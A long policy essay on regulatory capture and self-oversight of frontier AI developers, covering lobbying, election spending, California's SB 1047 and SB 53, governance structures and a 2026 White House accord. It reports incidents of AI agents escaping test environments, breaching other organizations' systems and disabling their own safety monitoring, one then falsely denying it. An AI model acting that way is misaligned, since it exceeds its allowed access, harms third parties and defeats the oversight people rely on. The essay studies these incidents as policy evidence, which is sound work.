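The restrictions on Fable 5 ended in June 2026 after Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, worked with officials on a fix. That is some evidence for the third part of a charge of capture. But if the fix worked, lifting the order was in the public interest, and the charge fails at the first part. Settling the question would take independent tests of the fix, rather than more evidence of meetings between Anthropic and officials.

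Much of the statistical research also falls short of the standard. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that agencies whose staff respond to the prospect of outside jobs typically impose 8.9 fewer rules and 2.1 million fewer hours of compliance work, but this is evidence of capture only if the missing rules were worth having.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than nothing. Only strong capture is an argument for abolishing the regulator. Neither kind is easy to prove when the rules are secret, like the National Security Agency's threshold for "covered" models.

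### What makes AI easier to capture

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely, including developers' superior knowledge of their models. The largest developers have already organized politically, while future founders have no lobbyists. Competition also gives the leading developers a motive to capture their regulators. R Street reports that five or six companies have held the lead at different times, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023.

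R Street adds public fear to the list, using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. On this view, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and large developers can use the advocates' sincerity as cover while backing rules that burden smaller rivals. The theory describes a real risk, but it doesn't establish whether the fears are justified, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that some of them were.

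Scholars and policy writers disagree about how often technology companies seek such rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Ball thinks the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for barriers against competitors. He wrote his paper while working at think tanks, and the Revolving Door Project now lists him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI. AI companies' own lobbying is more direct evidence on this question than the industry's general history.

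Ball is more worried about capture by people whom AI threatens. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies could all lose business to it, and some of their lobbies are among the most powerful in American politics. A central regulator with authority over AI in general would give them a single place to apply pressure. They could, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Such a rule might sometimes protect patients or clients, but it would also protect the professionals' incomes, much as the weight limits on trucks protected the railways.

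Ball concludes that legislatures should settle these conflicts instead of an agency, and he would have competing private bodies oversee frontier developers. But Stigler thought industries got their favours from legislatures, and Ball's own example of a rule requiring professional review comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. Narrowing the agency's remit would address Ball's objection more directly. If the agency could act only on dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, lawyers and teachers would have little reason to lobby it, though developers would have as much reason as before.

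## How AI companies have influenced the rules written for them

American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government, which makes lobbying the easiest part of their influence to measure. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives these totals for the first half of 2026:

| Developer | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Trend |
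|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | similar to recent years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | similar to recent years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $5.9 million in the third, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

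Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, and met members of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). That quarter ended with the dispute over the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5.

These totals are rough because companies do not have to report how much they spent on each issue. Meta's total, for example, includes lobbying about social media. The totals also leave out lobbying in the states, advertising and grants to universities. They are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. Anthropic's lobbying spending over six months was about two millionths of its first-day stock market value, so it could easily afford far more.

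### The 2026 elections

Developers and their investors spent much more on the midterm elections, mainly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It advocates a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, announced a $20 million donation to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

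The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 percent of it ($21.3 million) for and against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written an AI regulation bill, lost the Democratic primary in June. He said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". New York's law for frontier developers still takes effect in January 2027.

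After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the analysis behind these figures, attributes the change to a backlash in both parties. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, an arrangement that a watchdog group says broke federal disclosure rules.

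The AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though much of its own money came from the AI industry. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

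*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, with about $170 million from crypto, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. White found that most of the money spent in competitive races backed losers. She also explains why a super PAC's win rate can mislead. Fairshake, the main crypto group, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

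Such money buys influence as well as seats. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. The losses in November probably made the threat less frightening.

### Influence that spending records miss

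For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a law on frontier AI safety. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence American rules and asked which mattered most.

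| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Presenting AI policy as a race against China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Funding laboratories and professorships | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
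| Influence over the media | Sponsored articles and events | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first because it can settle an argument before anyone drafts a law. For example, a company that publishes its own safety policy gives legislators a ready-made model. One former congressional staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", where they have more data than anybody else. Experts identified donations and gifts as important in only four interviews. One more expert expected them to become important, and they did in the 2026 elections.

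Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those three thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The group named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when policy has departed from the public interest.

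Because the counts measure only how many experts in a small, hand-picked group shared an impression, they cannot show that agenda-setting changed more rules than donations did. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also predate every rule that now binds American frontier developers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of AI companies' influence on regulation. They first drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, based on earlier studies and on discussions among seven experts who met weekly for ten months. The list includes lobbying, bribery, "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". Two people then read each article and marked the mechanisms they found. They counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common argument against regulation,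 that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

How the researchers chose the articles strongly affected these results. They drew 25 at random from a collection of articles about capture that the experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. That gap reflects what journalists write about more than how often companies lobby.

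The categories were also hard to apply. Working separately, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion. The list is so broad that an accusation that a company broke copyright law counts as capture even if no official changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot establish any effect on regulation, but they also conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

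Federal agencies often invite public comment before writing a rule, and they publish the replies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI, after excluding short and duplicate submissions. It uses a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

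Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited 67 percent more sources than individual companies, and over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may be dividing the work, with the associations making the formal legal case. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but universities and government bodies cited their own at least as often.

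The "businesses" in the study include any company that commented, so the figures are not specific to frontier developers. Counting citations also misses evidence that only a developer has, such as unpublished test results. A regulator may ignore even a well-sourced comment. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Public comments may also be a poor place to look for influence, since a company that can get a private meeting has less need to comment publicly.

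### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Comparing a bill's successive drafts with companies' requests is a more direct way to look for company influence. California is the best case because companies made their requests in public letters and the legislature published each draft.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down and, in later drafts, hire outside auditors. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them. The attorney general could have sued a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt.

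Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Anthropic offered in July to support it if Wiener changed it, and in August he announced amendments that he credited in part to Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a replacement by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed.

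| Request | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no new state agency | Largely adopted; a smaller board replaced the division | Adopted; developers report to the existing emergency services office |
| Anthropic: no penalties before harm has occurred or is imminent | Largely adopted; the attorney general could still seek a court order | Not adopted, but the penalties are for breaking reporting rules or the developer's own safety framework |
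| Meta: no liability for harm that other people do with a model | Rejected; developers had to take reasonable care | Adopted in effect; the law contains no such duty |
| OpenAI: leave frontier safety to the federal government | Rejected | Adopted in small part; the state may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first offence. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly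 before the final vote.

Anthropic's influence on the 2024 amendments is hard to dispute, because Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged it. The larger change from SB 1047 to SB 53 gave the companies much of what they wanted, but they may not have been the reason for it. Several Democratic members of Congress and some academics also opposed SB 1047. Newsom objected that it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, a concern that OpenAI's small but capable o1-mini had just illustrated. He then appointed a group of experts, whose 2025 report emphasized transparency, and Wiener drew on that report for SB 53.

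### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators of frontier models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

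Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The imminent-risk test closely resembles Anthropic's request to California two years earlier that there be no penalties until harm had happened or was imminent. A high threshold protects developers from officials who act on a hunch, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after the Fable 5 order. But a high threshold also puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows less about the model than the developer does. If officials cannot compel the developer to provide evidence, they may be unable to show that a risk is imminent until it is too late to prevent the harm.

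Congress has not enacted the draft, so none of Anthropic's requests in it have become law. The only documented change so far is the one Anthropic agreed to make under pressure from its critics. Without the leak, the public might have seen only a bill with a legislator's name on it. Members of Congress may use a company's text, and lobbyists often supply it, but colleagues and voters can judge the text better if they know who wrote it.

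### Two opposing charges of capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company's support for state laws was damaging start-ups. In November 2026, Amodei outlined federal legislation that would, among other things, let the government block risky training. Sacks again called it regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

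Other critics on the right have made similar arguments. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, compares AI developers to the airlines that captured the Civil Aeronautics Board. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is too weak a word, because big business created the rules in the first place. Some on the left also distrust the developers' proposals. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

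The opposite charge is that companies capture policy by resisting regulation. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this more. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, citing Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The firm later became a main backer of Leading the Future.

Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups because they are among its most important customers. The first point is stronger because anyone can check it, while a company can sell to some start-ups and still be glad to see others fail. Leading the Future's supporters argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. This may be true, even though it is also what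 their investors would like officials to believe.

Arguments about motive are hard to settle because a company can sincerely want a rule that also makes it money. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, it also matters whether the industry moved policy away from the public interest.

Sacks's charge is weak on that question if the public interest requires a market that newcomers can enter. SB 53's main duties do not apply to small companies, and they cost little compared with training a frontier model. To prove the charge, someone would have to find companies that stayed out of the market, or left it, because of the law. Anthropic's federal draft does not fit Sacks's theory well either. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would benefit more from strict licensing than from a bill that makes it hard for the government to block anyone's model.

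A subtler version of his charge is more plausible. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it. SB 53 did this to some extent, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before it passed. The companies most likely to bear new costs were other large developers that had done less. But this harms the public only if publishing a framework is a waste of money.

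The charge against companies that resist regulation is better supported. In California, companies lobbied openly against SB 1047, the governor vetoed it, and its replacement has no duty of care and no outside audits. Although the veto may have had other causes, this is strong evidence that the industry moved policy in its favor.

Nobody has shown that the missing duties would have made the public safer, so it is still disputed whether policy moved away from the public interest. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026, the year of the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records could determine whether a competent auditor could have found the weaknesses behind the break-in. Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028, will provide further evidence.

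## Developers overseeing themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. In most cases, then, the company that wants to sell a model still decides whether it is safe enough to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, is a fairly typical plan for making that decision.

The 2025 version covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one. For example, a model reaches High for biology if it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Staff test each new model and report what it can do. If it crosses a threshold, they also describe the safeguards they have added, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A panel of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads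 the reports and recommends whether to go ahead. Executives can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of directors oversees their decisions.

Staff have to use judgement throughout. No instrument measures "meaningful help", and when testers fail to get a dangerous answer, the model may be safe or they may have asked the wrong questions. They also know that a bad result could delay a launch that the value of their shares depends on. Altman seems to recognize this pressure. Basu reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

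An internal process is fast, and it lets staff examine a model while it is still in training. But staff who find a danger can only warn about it. OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings, and they had the authority to do so.

### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some power over the company to a body that is supposed to put its mission ahead of profit.

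At Anthropic this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in that company. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment could change it.

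Public shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to release a model early or to be careful. The founders, who include the chief executive, have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would greatly reduce their financial stake but not their voting control. The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board, so to stop a release that the executives wanted, they would need directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive.

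OpenAI's formal arrangement looks stronger. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this power with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in October 2025. But when the new structure took effect, every foundation director also sat on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

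| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Executives | Executives |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, or the foundation's safety committee |
| Who chooses the board | The trust elects a majority | The foundation appoints and can remove directors |
| Who controls other shareholder votes | The founders, with 50.1 percent | No shareholder had a majority in October 2025 |

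The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the formal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but they could not keep him out. They dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out soon left the board. The directors had not accused him of breaking a safety rule, so this was not a clean test of safety oversight. Still, a committee that tries to block a lucrative model will probably face opposition from the same employees and investors. Anthropic's trustees have not yet had a public dispute of this kind.

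### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 extends the idea of internal checks to more companies. It is named after "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed White House commitments in 2023, are not among them.

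The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
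2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking followed several disclosures by AI developers. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

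The audit results go to the board's committee. The accord does not require the company to show them to the government or the public, and it carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). A regulator might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive under ordinary consumer law, but it would first have to learn that the company had broken it.

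The committee's independence also depends on who elects the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who presses an auditor's complaint too hard.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, notes that the signatories also did not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that one developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and get a favourable report. Another could pay for a thorough examination, and both would have kept their word. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, though the definitions are missing regardless of her interest in the matter.

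Reactions to the accord mostly followed people's views of regulation. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways and saw in it a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that it leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Even the signatories and the White House seemed to disagree about how much the accord achieves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while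 Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono's optimism depends on those meetings producing standards specific enough for an outsider to check.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented them as a step companies could take while the government moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

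In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far the 16 companies had met their eight commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in each company's publications and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole group discussed the rest.

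The average company scored about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Nvidia scored 50 percent and Apple 13. The original seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September.

Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
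|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92 percent | Half the companies made no such models and passed by default; the other half averaged 84 percent |
| Sharing information about risks | 53 percent | All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 percent | Eight companies scored zero |
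| Protecting model weights | 17 percent | Eleven companies scored zero |

(The average for information sharing comes from the scores on its four items. For model weights, the body of the paper gives 23 percent, but the company scores it lists average 17, the figure in its abstract.)

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme against insider threats. For the testing commitment, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every risk on the White House's list.

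A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have had good security that it preferred not to describe. The companies had promised to publish what they did only in the commitment on public reporting. Some scores, however, were generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected.

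The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories scored higher because their normal business practices were closer to the commitments.

They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and let the public verify the results. The 2026 accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, since it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, though Nvidia is an odd fit. It is no more precise, and no easier for the public to verify. The external auditor could be an advance, because nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, but the public will not benefit much if only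 directors read the auditor's report.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also avoid breaking its commitments by rewriting them. In the April 2025 revision of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

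In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company replaced it with a weaker commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. The company also promised to publish more about its models' risks and its safety plans.

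Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a single company. If Anthropic paused and a less careful rival took its customers, the world might be no safer. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. To solve this problem, a company needs some assurance that its rivals will pause too. It cannot get that by improving its own framework, and a voluntary pledge with no penalty hardly provides it.

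SB 53 helps only a little. A developer can still drop a promise from its framework, though it must publish the new version and give its reasons.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). An agent is a model that can carry out tasks by itself, for example by running software or using websites.

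In June, one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it left a government unaware for months of an intrusion into a health system; if it did not know, its monitoring had missed a break-in by its own agent. Either would be a serious failure of self-oversight, though the remedies differ. A legal reporting deadline would address a company's reluctance to disclose, while better monitoring, or an outsider with access to the logs, might have caught the breach sooner. California's 15-day deadline might not have helped Australia, because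 it covers only incidents that the law defines as critical, and developers report them to California.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are a particular problem for the accord because its first layer is a company's own monitoring. An auditor who relies on the monitoring records may not see what an agent did while the monitoring was off.

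OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, many of which outsiders might never have discovered. Companies that disclose incidents look worse than those that keep them secret, so counting published incidents is a poor way to compare developers. The incidents also don't prove that a public inspector would have prevented them. But OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, and less than two years later its agents were breaking into other people's systems. A high score for public commitments evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer will be able to control its later, more capable models.

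### The chemical industry's promise

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves for much longer. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours, and from 1989 it required all its members to take part.

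In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Once the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

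King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it cleaned up, and in those years no outside body verified its progress. A company could therefore benefit from its competitors' efforts while making little effort itself. Members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not observe, which makes their comparison less certain than an experiment. In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger adjusted for companies' decision to join and reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

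The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care made them about 69 percent less likely at members' plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI developers that regulate themselves may be better at preventing leaks of their own secrets than at preventing harm to strangers.

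### Why nuclear operators police each other

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

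Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the decade after INPO's founding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety agency, also tightened its rules in that period, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone. Still, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had transformed the industry.

The main reason, which Rees's title describes, is that after Three Mile Island operators believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The law also gives them a financial reason to care how other companies run their plants. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, currently $500 million, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns.

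INPO also relies on the NRC to get companies to act. INPO had criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and shut the plant down. Only after that did INPO tell the owner's board that its executives were to blame, and the top two left.

Industry self-oversight can still fail when combined with government regulation. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick. Neither INPO, the industry's own oversight body, nor the NRC, the government regulator, had caught it.

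Most of the conditions behind INPO's success do not hold for the signatories of the White House Accord:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Accord signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Members pay for each other's accidents | Yes, by law | No, apart from damage to the industry's reputation |
| A public regulator can step in | Yes; the NRC can close a plant and see INPO's reports | In part; the EU can withdraw a model, and Washington has used export controls |
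| Members have little reason to compete | Mostly true when INPO began, as many were local monopolies | No |
| A bad assessment has consequences | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | None in the accord |
| Engineers broadly agree on safe operation | Yes | No |
| All the main companies belong | Yes | No; Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers are outside |

Legislators could create some of these conditions. If a law made each large developer pay up to $10 billion towards the damage from a rival's disaster, Google would have a strong reason to find out how OpenAI tests its agents, and to complain if it was worried by what it learned. An agency with the power to stop releases could act on those complaints.

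Competition would be harder to deal with. When INPO began, an operator in Ohio lost little by showing its methods to a visiting engineer from Georgia, because the two companies did not sell electricity to the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, and an engineer from one who inspected the other could learn things worth billions. Frontier developers would therefore probably need inspectors who do not work for a competitor. They would also need to understand better what makes a model safe, because peer inspectors cannot enforce good practice until the industry has worked out what it is.

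## An industry-funded regulator supervised by government

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes binding rules for an industry and enforces them on every company in it. A government agency can overrule the SRO. This puts something like the nuclear industry's arrangement into law. The SRO employs its own inspectors, so no developer would have to open its files to a rival's engineers. Several proposals in 2026 would create an SRO for frontier AI, all modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

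### How FINRA works

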